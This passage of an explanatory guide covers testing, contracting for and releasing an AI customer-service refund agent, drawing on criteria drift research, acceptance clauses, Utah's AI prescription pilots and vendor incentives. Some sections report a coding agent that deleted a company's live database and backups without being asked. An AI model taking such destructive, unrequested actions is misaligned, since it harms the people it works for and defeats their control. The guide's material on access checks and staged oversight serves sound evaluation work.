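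Marking outputs changed the participants' criteria, an effect that Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had been rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

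Adding a criterion is usually an improvement, because the person has discovered a requirement that nobody had written down. Reinterpreting one is riskier, because although the original rule may have been too strict, the person may also be lowering the standard to match what the model does. For example, the head of customer service might first require the agent to explain every refusal, then decide after reading thirty curt refusals that explanations are optional.

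The study's nine participants each spent less than an hour on one simple task, so it can show that criteria drift happens but not how common or how large it is. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would stop changing with more time, since they depend on the outputs people see, but the study was too short to test that.

Two later papers start from this finding. *Who's Keeping Score?* (August 2026) points out that several evaluation tools still require users to state their criteria first, and presents a tool, Attune, that derives criteria by comparing outputs with different scores. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes a method that derives criteria from the differences between several attempts at the same task, without needing a user's grades. For the shop, that could mean running the agent five times on the same complaint and asking the head of customer service which differences matter.

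Other research suggests that people can change their judgments without improving them. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their overall scores were only moderately consistent, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance, and the weight they gave each quality stayed stable. Despite the title, this is better evidence of inconsistency than of standards moving in one direction. The finding may also apply less to refunds, which should be easier to judge than research ideas.

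*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who assessed chatbot answers over several rounds became more familiar with the criteria without necessarily becoming more accurate. They tended to trust an answer more if it listed more references, whether or not the references were good.

### Fixed versions with recorded changes

If the shop fixes its criteria before reading any conversations, it will leave something out, but if it revises them while looking at the results that decide the release, it can talk itself into approving a bad agent.

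One answer is to learn from one set of conversations and decide on another:

1. The head of customer service writes version 1 of the criteria and uses it to mark about 30 trial conversations. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.
2. The head revises the criteria and marks the same conversations again under the new wording. The result is version 2, with a date on it.
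3. The integrator runs the agent on new scenarios, and version 2 alone decides the release.
4. If those results reveal a missing criterion, it goes into version 3. The record states who made the change, why, and which results that person had already seen.

In the last step, the shop can tighten the criteria and hold the release at once if the tests reveal a danger nobody had thought of. But if somebody wants to relax a rule that the agent has just broken, the relaxed rule should apply only to a new test with new scenarios.

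A record lets the owner see that someone lowered the pass threshold from 95% to 90% two days after the agent scored 92%, but it doesn't prevent the change.

Changing the criteria is also a reason to recheck the model grader. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 medical conversations. A grader that followed the criteria would have reversed its verdict every time. The grader tested did so in 17% of cases for answers from one model and 32% for answers from another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts. If the shop decides that refusals need a reason after all, the integrator should update the human marks on its labelled conversations and test the grader on them again.

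### Criteria for the refund agent

Version 2 of the shop's criteria might look like this:

- **Scenarios:** The agent faces 100 new test customers, of whom 60 are entitled to a refund and 40 are not. Ten of the 40 change their story after a refusal. Nobody may remove a scenario after the test unless the test itself was broken, and the report must list any removals.
- **Correct result:** The agent pays the right amount, gives a true reason, and hands the conversation to an employee if the scenario requires it.
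- **Minimum task rate:** The agent must handle at least 90% of conversations correctly, allowing for chance. In 100 conversations, 96 or more correct means approval and 84 or fewer means rejection.
- **Actions that must never occur:** The agent must not pay anyone who isn't entitled to the money, change another customer's record, or reveal another customer's details. One occurrence blocks the release.
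- **Human benchmark:** Two employees decide the same 100 cases without seeing the correct endings. If the agent does worse than either of them, the person who signs must explain in writing why the shop should accept that.
- **Inconclusive result:** With 85 to 95 correct, the integrator runs 100 more new scenarios, once. The agent needs 189 correct out of all 200, or it does not go live.
- **Signature:** The head of customer service signs for the shop, by name. The integrator's project lead signs that the counts are accurate. The shop's owner may waive the minimum task rate with a written reason, but nobody may waive the list of forbidden actions.

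The shop chose 90% because its staff can correct about five mishandled requests a day. The counts come from the Wilson interval, which lies entirely above 90% with 96 correct and entirely below it with 84. Immediate approval is a demanding standard, since an agent whose true success rate is 95% would meet it only 44% of the time.

Even after forty conversations without a wrongful payment, the true rate of such payments could be as high as about 7%, so the shop would also want a low cap on refunds at first.

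Now suppose the integrator runs the test and gets these results:

| Test customers | Number | Fully correct | Right money, other fault | Wrong money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entitled to a refund | 60 | 57 | 2 (false reason) | 1 (refused) |
| Not entitled, story stays the same | 30 | 28 | 2 (no handover) | 0 |
| Not entitled, story changes | 10 | 8 | 1 (no handover) | 1 ($60 paid) |
| Total | 100 | 93 | 5 | 2 |

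A vendor might apply different criteria to the same 100 conversations. It leaves conversations in which customers change their story out of the score and reports them separately as attack tests. It counts each of the remaining 90 as correct if the right amount of money moved, which code can check. The agent gets 89 right, or 99%, and passes because the vendor's pass mark is 90%.

Under the shop's criteria, the agent gets 93 of 100 scenarios right, but one of its errors is a $60 payment to someone who wasn't entitled to it, which blocks the release. Without that error, the agent would have had 94 correct, which is inconclusive, and the integrator would have had to run another 100 scenarios.

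Both sides counted correctly, and each of the vendor's choices is defensible on its own. The agent would score 98% and pass even if the vendor included the ten difficult customers. The shop can therefore learn little from the score without the criteria, and it should ask for both before it signs.

### Acceptance tests in contracts

The shop's criteria will have more force in the contract than in an email. Delivered work must pass an acceptance test before the client has to accept it, and often before the client makes the final payment. For agents, *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), a guide to contracts with integrators by the law firm Mayer Brown, suggests replacing the usual single successful test with statistical tests on an agreed set of cases, with thresholds for accuracy and speed. According to the guide, the client generally controls the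 policy on which risks are tolerable.

The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), written for contracts under the law of England and Wales, includes a model clause for custom systems that requires both supplier and customer to carry out acceptance testing "in accordance with Schedule [♦]", where the diamond marks a blank. A companion clause makes the supplier keep the test records, which the drafters note can be important in proving a breach. The version for off-the-shelf products has no acceptance test, and the supplier does not promise that the system will meet the customer's individual requirements. A shop that buys a standard agent may well be offered terms like these.

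In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticizes the society's clauses for mostly referring to detailed schedules without proposing any default text. The EU's model clauses for public buyers don't cover acceptance, according to Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU*. The *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* from the Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency includes an optional clause on acceptance testing and a form for an acceptance certificate.

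*Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services* (Bridge, Costales and colleagues, 2026), a newer American model contract, contains a more specific promise. The provider guarantees a minimum accuracy on a named set of test cases. The test itself is no more specific, because the percentage is blank and the schedule that should describe the test cases is marked "to be drafted". The guarantee covers performance during the contract, so it isn't a gate before launch. If the provider misses the accuracy target for two measurement periods in a row, the customer may end the contract and get a partial refund.

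Bridge and colleagues wrote the toolkit from the customer's side, but it settles performance disputes using the provider's own measurement data and the agreed method. The customer gets reasonable access to that data. Another clause lets the customer stay on the same model version for at least 12 months, which would help keep the agent in use close to the one that passed.

The four choices belong in the blanks in these documents, so the shop could attach version 2 of its criteria as the missing schedule. The integrator may not accept all of it. Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) advises that providers generally refuse to guarantee perfection, but are more willing to promise that an agent will stay within its authority if the contract defines that authority clearly. An integrator can also reasonably ask for relief if the shop sends the wrong returns policy or takes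 a month to answer questions.

The list of forbidden actions can also go into the contract. *Agentic AI contracts*, by the Australian law firm Lander & Rogers, recommends making such a list a formal condition of acceptance, along with tests that the agent refuses dangerous requests. Its example is PocketOS, a software company whose founder said in April 2026 that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and backups without being asked.

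Ordinary software contract wording can weaken the pass criteria. Under one sample clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Acceptance Testing and Acceptance Clause in Contracts*, a product can't fail because of "minor failures that do not materially affect its operational use". An integrator could argue that one forbidden $60 payment in 100 conversations is minor. The shop's contract should therefore state that the agent fails the whole test if it takes any forbidden action.

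Silence or early use can also count as acceptance. A clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Acceptance Testing Procedure Clause in Contracts* gives the customer one business day to run the tests and treats the work as accepted in certain circumstances. A 40-person shop could easily miss that deadline in December. Sprintlaw's *Contract Acceptance Testing* advises settling whether live use counts as acceptance. If it does, a shop that lets the agent answer real customers during a dispute may have already accepted it.

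Shumaker's *The AI Benchmark*, another law firm's guide, adds that the contract should specify who pays for the test, who may challenge the result, and how the parties can change a threshold. It suggests having an independent expert run the test when the stakes or the distrust are high enough. An expert might cost the kitchenware shop more than the refunds at risk. A cheaper protection is a clause that lets the shop write 30 of the 100 scenarios and keep them from the integrator until the day of the test.

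## Staged release, re-testing and failures after approval

Even if the refund agent meets every criterion in the contract, it will not yet have dealt with a real customer, and its clean test results don't rule out more wrongful payments than the kitchenware shop could afford. A staged release lets the shop gather better evidence while someone can still catch the mistakes. Each stage needs a condition for moving forward and a trigger for going back.

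### Four steps for the refund agent

| Step | What the agent does | What the shop measures | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Proposes a decision on every real request, while staff decide as usual without seeing it | How often agent and staff agree, and who was right when they didn't | A proposed payment to someone with no right to it |
| Approval | Writes the reply and prepares the refund for an employee to approve or change | Proposals approved unchanged, errors staff catch, errors they miss | A wrongful payment that an employee let through |
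| Limited release | Acts alone on refunds of up to $20 | Wrongful payments, complaints, how long handed-over customers wait | One wrongful payment, or more complaints than staff can answer |
| Wider autonomy | Acts alone up to $50, and later $200 | The same, from a 10% sample of conversations and every complaint | One wrongful payment above $20, or a worsening sample |

At fifty requests a day, a two-week shadow run produces 700 comparisons. If the agent and the staff disagree on 8% of them, the head of customer service has 56 cases to settle, ideally without knowing which decision was the agent's. Some will be mistakes by staff. If five requests a day come from people with no right to a refund, the run also includes 70 requests the agent should refuse. Even if it refuses all 70, its true error rate on such requests could still be about 4%.

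A shadow run can't test a whole conversation because the customer replies to the employee's messages, not the agent's. After the first exchange, the agent is working from the employee's conversation with the customer instead of its own.

In the approval step, customers see the agent's words for the first time. Fifty approvals at a minute each take under an hour a day, but an employee who has approved 300 correct refunds in a row will probably stop opening the orders. The approval rate then approaches 100% whether the agent is good or not. The integrator can test whether employees are still checking by adding a few wrong proposals each week, which the software won't pay out. If employees approve three out of ten of these, the shop's human check is weak.

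Large websites often begin a release with a small share of their traffic. On a site with a million visitors a day, 1% is 10,000 people. The shop gets 50 requests a day, so a 10% share is five a day, or 150 a month. Perhaps 15 of those come from people with no right to a refund. Even if the agent correctly refuses all 15, the upper limit on its error rate for such requests is 18%. If 6% of the agent's 150 customers complain, against 4% of everyone else, that is only three more complaints than the agent's group would make at the 4% rate.

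A small firm learns more by limiting the size of the refunds an agent can approve than by limiting the share of requests it handles. If the agent handles every refund of up to $20, the shop gets results faster and no single mistake costs more than $20. The drawback is that small claims may be more honest than large ones, since few people bother to lie for so little money, so the results may not show how well the agent handles dishonest claims. When the shop raises the limit, employees should go back to approving the newly allowed refunds for a while.

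Later, when the agent acts alone on most requests, sampling can miss rare errors. If the agent makes a wrongful payment in one conversation in 200, or seven or eight a month, a 10% sample has only slightly better than an even chance of including any of them. Code can check every payment for warning signs, such as a second refund on the same order, while people review the refusals. Refusals need this review because a customer who was wrongly refused may never come back, even to complain.

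The shop also has to be able to undo a release. AWS lists unrehearsed rollback plans among common mistakes, because a team may discover during an emergency that it lacks a permission, or that the old prompt doesn't fit the new tools. A rehearsal at the shop might take ten minutes on a quiet morning. An employee who works Saturdays should switch the agent off and check that customers' emails arrive in the staff inbox.

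### Utah's acne pilot

Private firms rarely publish their stages, but Utah publishes the agreements under which it lets companies try AI in regulated work. On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a startup based in New York, began a pilot there in which its AI assesses photographs of a patient's face and can issue a first prescription for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's account of the stages:

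- For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient. This lasts at least four weeks.
- For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
- From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician.

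To move on, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

Nolla drafted the plan and the state of Utah approved it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires Nolla to follow its own final proposal and safety protocol, which are attached as a schedule. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, applicants may propose benchmarks, but the office and the profession's regulator must approve them, with advice from clinicians. The state's role is like that of a client negotiating pass criteria with an integrator, except that the state can withdraw permission to operate.

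All parties must sign any amendment to Nolla's proposal, so the state can't tighten a stage without the company's consent. However, the state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company must report a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event within 24 hours. The AI then stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. A missed benchmark stops the pilot from advancing. The software must also apply hard stops, which block or refer any patient who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The office requires a record of no missed hard stops before a pilot of this kind can advance.

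These are sensible rules, but 100 patients provide little evidence for applying them. Agreement on 95 of 100 prescriptions is compatible with a true rate from 89% to 98%. Acne creams seldom do serious harm within a few weeks, so there would probably be no serious adverse events even if the AI often chose badly. Hard stops are even more difficult to judge: if only five of the first 100 applicants are pregnant, the AI has had only five chances to miss that stop. The office describes pilots advancing after good results "across hundreds of cases", which is more than Nolla's opening stage includes.

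Simulated patients can fill part of the gap. Nolla's chief medical advisor, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand, and describes the pilot as "just a chance to do it live". Nolla could learn a great deal about hard stops from those cases if enough of them involved patients who gave vague or contradictory answers, but it would learn less about how patients photograph their own faces in poor light.

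The 95% agreement target has another weakness if the physicians see the AI's prescription before forming their own opinion, because people tend to go along with a reasonable suggestion. Having them choose a treatment first would take more of their time but give a more trustworthy figure.

### Utah's earlier agreements on renewals

Utah had already tried a staged release on a simpler task. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. A later pilot with Legion Health covers psychiatric medication.

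| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals of common medicines | Renewals of some psychiatric medicines | First prescriptions for acne |
| Review before issue | First 250 patients, under the original plan | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Next stage | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients |
| Agreement needed to advance | No figure in the proposal | Over 98%, then over 99% | 95% |

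The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. Doctronic's proposal lists "physician concordance rate" as a benchmark without stating what rate would be good enough. Without a numerical threshold, whoever reviews the results after the first 250 patients has to decide whether they are good enough. The two newer pilots are better in this respect.

Nolla has the lowest target even though its AI starts new treatments, perhaps partly because two good dermatologists can prescribe different creams for the same face, whereas a renewal is mostly a yes-or-no decision. An unsuitable acne cream also tends to do less harm than a mistake with psychiatric medication. But if disagreement often doesn't indicate a mistake, the agreement rate is a poor measure of safety, and the physicians should also record how much harm each disagreement could have done. Doctronic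 already does this, and rated its reported disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to a status update on the office's page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Doctronic's original plan also had a flaw that any small firm could repeat, which was to count reviews across all drugs together. *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published by Fierce Healthcare, reports that the pilot covers 191 drugs. If 250 patients had one renewal each, that would average 1.3 reviews per drug. Because some drugs are far more common than others, the AI could have advanced without a physician checking any renewals for many of the drugs. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines advances separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group, and two drugs have come off the list. The shop can do the same by keeping engraved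 goods under human approval until the agent has handled enough of them, even if it already handles chipped mugs well.

The state also cited the stages in its defence when doctors objected. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained about how it had learned of the agreement and asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Officials refused a day later in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic* (2026), because a physician was still checking every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

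That is a good answer for the opening stage. But the board was worried about the AI authorising renewals by itself, which would happen only later, so the refusal mostly postponed the argument. The pilot had been signed six months earlier and was still in its opening stage. The office's status update, from about three months after launch, mentions no serious safety incidents. An outside team had found possible weaknesses by deliberately attacking the system, and the office had no robust evidence yet of benefits to patients.

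Other companies may be less patient. If a company expects to save money only once human review ends, it has a reason to rush the stages that require it. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) describes three pilots that Utah added in October, which could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

Referring a case to a person also helps only if that person responds in time. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's AI must refer patients with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects, and that urgent reviews should reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. With an eight-hour working day, that could be three working days. The shop's agent might likewise hand over every difficult case correctly on a Friday evening and leave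 the customers waiting until Monday.

### Which changes need a new gate

The shop approves one specific combination of model version, instructions, tools, permissions and policy documents. The integrator should give that combination a version number and release exactly what it tested. The live agent will differ from the tested one if somebody copies the instructions across by hand and loses a line, or if the live system calls the newest model when the tests used an older one.

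| Change | What could go wrong | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Any judgement may change | Full test suite, shadow run, then human approval |
| Instructions | A line about sounding friendlier makes the agent give in more easily | Full test suite |
| Tool | The agent uses it at the wrong moment or misreads what it returns | Software tests, scenarios that do and don't need the tool, then human approval |
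| Permission, such as a higher refund cap | The same mistake costs more, and dishonest customers have more to gain | Tests for wrongful payments, the owner's signature, human approval of the newly allowed refunds |
| Returns policy | The agent follows the old rule, or the tests do | New correct endings for the affected scenarios, then the full suite |

Firms should run the full test suite even if they have only reworded a greeting in the agent's prompt. The suite costs little to run, and nobody can reliably tell from reading a prompt which sentence will affect how the agent handles refunds.

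A policy change affects the tests as well as the agent. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 45 days, an agent that correctly refunds a customer on day 40 will fail a scenario written for the old policy. The head of customer service has to correct the expected results before the agent is re-tested. AWS also warns against leaving test sets unrefreshed, because scores can stay high while customers run into problems the set doesn't cover.

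KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control, and Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13. The agreement bars Nolla from using the state's waiver for any service outside its proposal, so 500 successful acne prescriptions wouldn't entitle it to add either one. The shop could put a similar clause in its contract to stop the integrator from giving the agent new tools or higher limits without a signature.

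When a lab retires a model, the integrator has to switch by a date it didn't choose. It should run the suite on the successor as soon as the lab announces the date, recheck the model grader if that is changing too, and leave time for a shadow run. If the successor isn't good enough by the deadline, the integrator can't go back to the old version, and employees will have to answer the emails. The shop should make sure it still has employees who know how, because a year after the agent took over, it may not.

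A supplier can also change a model, or the software around it, without changing its name. Using a dated version helps where the lab offers one, and the 12-month commitment in the model contract by Bridge and colleagues would help for longer. The integrator could also run the same 50 scenarios every week and investigate if fewer than 45 pass. If the agent's true success rate falls from 95% to 85%, the next run has a 78% chance of triggering an investigation. If the rate stays at 95%, there will be a false alarm about twice a year. The test would usually miss a fall from 95% to 93%, so the shop still needs to read its complaints.

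These figures assume that the 50 results are independent and that the agent's mistakes vary from run to run. If the agent always fails the same two scenarios, the integrator should look for new failures instead, and one or two of those may be worth investigating.

### How often tested agents fail customers

The evidence on failures after approval comes mainly from surveys by VentureBeat, a technology news site. *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), based on VentureBeat's June 2026 survey of 157 organisations, reports that in the past year half had released an agent or another language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. A quarter had done so more than once.

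In August the figure was 61%, as Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*. The June figure is a share of all the organisations, while the August figure is a share of only those that test before release, so the difference doesn't show that agents got worse over the summer. If 18% of the June group did no testing, and so couldn't report such a failure, the June figure would also be 61% among those that did test.

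Both figures also count organisations, not releases. A company that makes 50 releases a year, each with a 2% chance of such a failure, has a 64% chance of at least one that year. A 2% failure rate might be a decent record, depending on how the failures affected customers. But only about a quarter of the June group ran real-time quality checks on live traffic, so some of the others may have had failures they never noticed.

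People seem to have become more cautious about basing decisions on automated tests alone. Among organisations that use autonomous agents, the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. Among all 140 August respondents, including those without such agents, the figure was 35%.

The change is statistically significant if the respondents are treated as random samples, but they were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. People who made final decisions on buying AI were 53% of the August group, up from 44% in July. That difference doesn't fully explain the change, because among those decision-makers, the share who already allowed some changes without human review, or were building towards it, fell from 88% to 61%. Plumb doesn't identify a cause, and two surveys a month apart are weak evidence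 of a trend.

The surveys also provide little evidence about small firms. The June survey covered only organisations with at least 100 employees, which excluded the kitchenware shop. A firm of 40 makes fewer releases, so it has fewer chances to fail, but it probably also tests less.

### A deleted database

PocketOS, a small firm, lost its live database and backups to a coding agent, according to its founder.

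A gate that only measured how well the agent wrote code could have missed this completely. An agent that completes 99 of 100 programming tasks may still have access that lets it destroy the company's data, and a programming test gives it no reason to try. A useful gate would have had to examine that access directly:

- Using every password and key the agent can reach, including any left in old files, an engineer tries to delete a copy of the database set up with the live system's permissions. The system must refuse.
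- The engineer tries the same with the backups. A backup that the agent can delete offers no protection from the agent.
- The engineer restores the data from a backup onto a spare machine and records how long it takes.
- In a sealed copy of the system, the agent gets tasks that it can't finish with the access it has. It passes if it stops and asks for help.

Repeated test runs are worth doing but give the weakest protection, because thirty runs without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of almost 10%. Access checks are ordinary software tests whose results don't depend on what the model decides to do. They need repeating whenever someone adds a tool or a password.

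The shop's refund agent needs to edit customers' records one at a time, but never needs to delete any. The integrator should give it a login that can't delete records, then check the restriction by trying to delete one with that login.

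## What vendors gain and risk when they test their own agents

The integrator runs most of the tests described so far, and it often gets the last part of its fee when the agent passes them. The results can still be correct, but the people who gain most from a pass aren't always the ones harmed if the pass is wrong, and the gains come before the harm.

| | Gain from a pass | Loss from a false pass |
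|---|---|---|
| Platform vendor | Usage fees and another client to mention in sales talks | Perhaps one small account |
| Integrator paid on go-live | The final payment, and staff free for the next job | Repair work, perhaps the client |
| Manager who proposed the project | Credit for a launch on time | Awkward questions, if still in the job |
| Shop's owner | Lower staff costs | Wrongful payments and lost customers |
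| End customer | Faster replies | Possibly a refund she was owed |

In a shop of 40 people, the head of customer service may have proposed a refund agent, written its pass criteria and signed its release. Someone with fifty emails a day to answer will want the agent to pass, so the owner might ask a second person to sign also, such as whoever does the accounts.

The shop's interests also differ from its customers'. If the agent wrongly refuses a $60 refund, the shop keeps $60 that it owes the customer. Unless she complains or stops buying, the mistake looks like a saving in the shop's accounts.

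### Two pass marks for one agent

Suppose three in four agents that reach the shop's gate fail 2% of conversations, and the rest fail 10%. The gate uses 50 tests. A mishandled request costs the shop $20 on average, and a bad agent mishandles four more requests a day than a good one. If the gate passes a bad agent and the shop takes 50 days to notice, this false pass costs the shop $4,000. Blocking any agent costs the shop $1,000, because employees have to answer the emails for another month.

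When the gate blocks a release, the integrator spends $2,000 on repairs and re-testing that it can't bill. A false pass costs the integrator nothing unless the shop notices and leaves, in which case the integrator loses $8,000 in future fees. If there is a 30% chance of that, a false pass costs the integrator $2,400 on average.

Each company's expected cost is

*B* × P(block) + *F* × P(bad agent approved)

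where *B* is its cost of a block and *F* is its cost of a false pass.

| Passes required in 50 tests | Shop's expected cost | Integrator's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $731 | $1,454 |
| 49 | $474 | $900 |
| 48 | **$393** | $629 |
| 47 | $451 | $552 |
| 46 | $576 | **$548** |
| No gate | $1,000 | $600 |

The shop should require 48 passes. The integrator would prefer 46, and although neither company has to cheat to arrive at its number, the lower threshold would let through almost four times as many bad agents.

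The integrator's choice depends heavily on whether the shop would notice a bad agent. If the chance of losing the client falls from 30% to 20%, a false pass costs the integrator $1,600, which is less than a block would cost, so its cheapest option is to have no gate. If the chance rises to 60%, the integrator will want 48 passes, the same as the shop. The two companies can agree on a pass mark even when their costs differ, but only if the shop has a good way of finding out how the agent performs.

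### Paying for each resolved case

Some vendors charge by result, which should bring their interests closer to the client's. The software company Intercom sells a customer-service agent called Fin. For companies that use Fin with another company's helpdesk, it costs $49 a month, which includes 50 resolutions, plus $0.99 for each additional "outcome". If Fin resolved 70% of the shop's 1,500 monthly requests, the monthly bill would be about $1,039.

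The most common outcome is presumably a resolution, which Intercom defines in a way that favors the company. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer writes something like "that helped". It is "assumed" if the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for more help, and 24 hours without a reply is enough. Intercom acknowledges that it bills for frustrated customers who leave.

The definition also has limits that favour the client. Intercom doesn't charge if the customer asks for a person, if Fin detects her frustration and hands her over, or if she never answers Fin's clarifying question. If she returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge. If she telephones the shop instead, the conversation would presumably still count as resolved.

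Intercom counts some borderline cases as resolutions, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. One is when a customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect some information first, and the customer stops replying at that point. Another is when an employee closes a conversation that Fin has answered but not escalated.

Zendesk, another customer-service platform, credits its chatbot with a resolution if the conversation has been inactive for 72 hours and an AI check finds that the bot's response was relevant. So the vendor's own software both does the work and determines whether the vendor bills for it. A relevant answer can also be wrong, for example if the bot answers a question about returns with last year's policy.

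According to a comment on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, one client checked the count of automated resolutions against about 100 real tickets and found that about 30% hadn't been resolved automatically. In the client's example, the software sent suggested articles and recorded a resolution because nobody wrote again for 72 hours. An employee then dealt with the request on Monday morning. This is one client's experience with an earlier version of the product, but any shop that closes at weekends should check for the same problem.

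Overcounted resolutions cost little at $0.99 each, but they do more damage if the shop uses the resolution rate as a pass mark. If 60 of 100 customers confirm that the agent helped, 25 leave without replying and 15 ask for a person, the reported resolution rate is 85%. If ten of the 25 silent customers gave up, the agent helped only 75. Confirmed resolutions can also include bad outcomes, such as when a customer lies about a cracked chopping board, receives $60 and writes "thanks".

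Payment by results still has an advantage over payment on go-live, because the vendor earns little from an agent that customers refuse to use. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, Intercom interviewee Lynch argues that the method ties the price to clients' success, and that clients can review what Fin resolved. Intercom and Zendesk both let clients look up the conversations behind the bill, a feature that Zendesk (2026) added in May. The shop could use it to pick 30 silent customers a month and ask them by email whether they got what they needed.

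### Auditors in Gujarat

Environmental auditors face a similar conflict when the factories they inspect also pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit, and they normally choose and pay the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The change had four parts:

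- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year, whatever the readings were.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more, from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit.

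The other plants kept the old system and paid about 24,000 rupees per audit, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. For the lower amount, some auditors probably didn't take a complete set of measurements.

Engineers also repeated measurements at a sample of these plants and found that 29% of the audits there had falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many false readings were just below it, where they would attract little attention. Duflo and colleagues note in a summary of the research that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when 59% were.

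Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. Reported pollution rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Auditors under the old system had understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations, so the new system corrected 50% to 70% of that understatement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing bad auditors. The plants then cut their actual emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

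All four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues did find some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped by itself.

The experiment is most relevant to AI agents when an integrator hires a tester and shows the report to its clients, because the integrator, like a polluting plant, wants a lenient report. The kitchenware shop wants an accurate one. An integrator that grades its own agent has even more control, since it doesn't have to find a lenient auditor. But integrators also have some reason to want their agents to work, while a factory gains little from an accurate measurement of its own emissions.

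### A sepsis model in hospitals

A vendor's figure can mislead a client even when the vendor has calculated it correctly. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, offers hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes how the university's researchers tested the model in 2021 on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital.

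The Michigan team measured the area under the curve (AUC) for Epic's model, the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team got 63%. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis.

Most of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and didn't count warnings that came after treatment began. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters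 to hospitals or patients. A test could similarly give a refund agent undeserved credit for cases that an employee had already settled by phone.

Epic released a revised sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, broadly in line with the 83% to 86% Epic had reported from three sites. The old model scored 65% to 84% on the same visits. The revision dealt with criticisms that outside researchers had made of the original, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version, compared with 95 on the new one.

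The new model still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or give its nurses far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own test.

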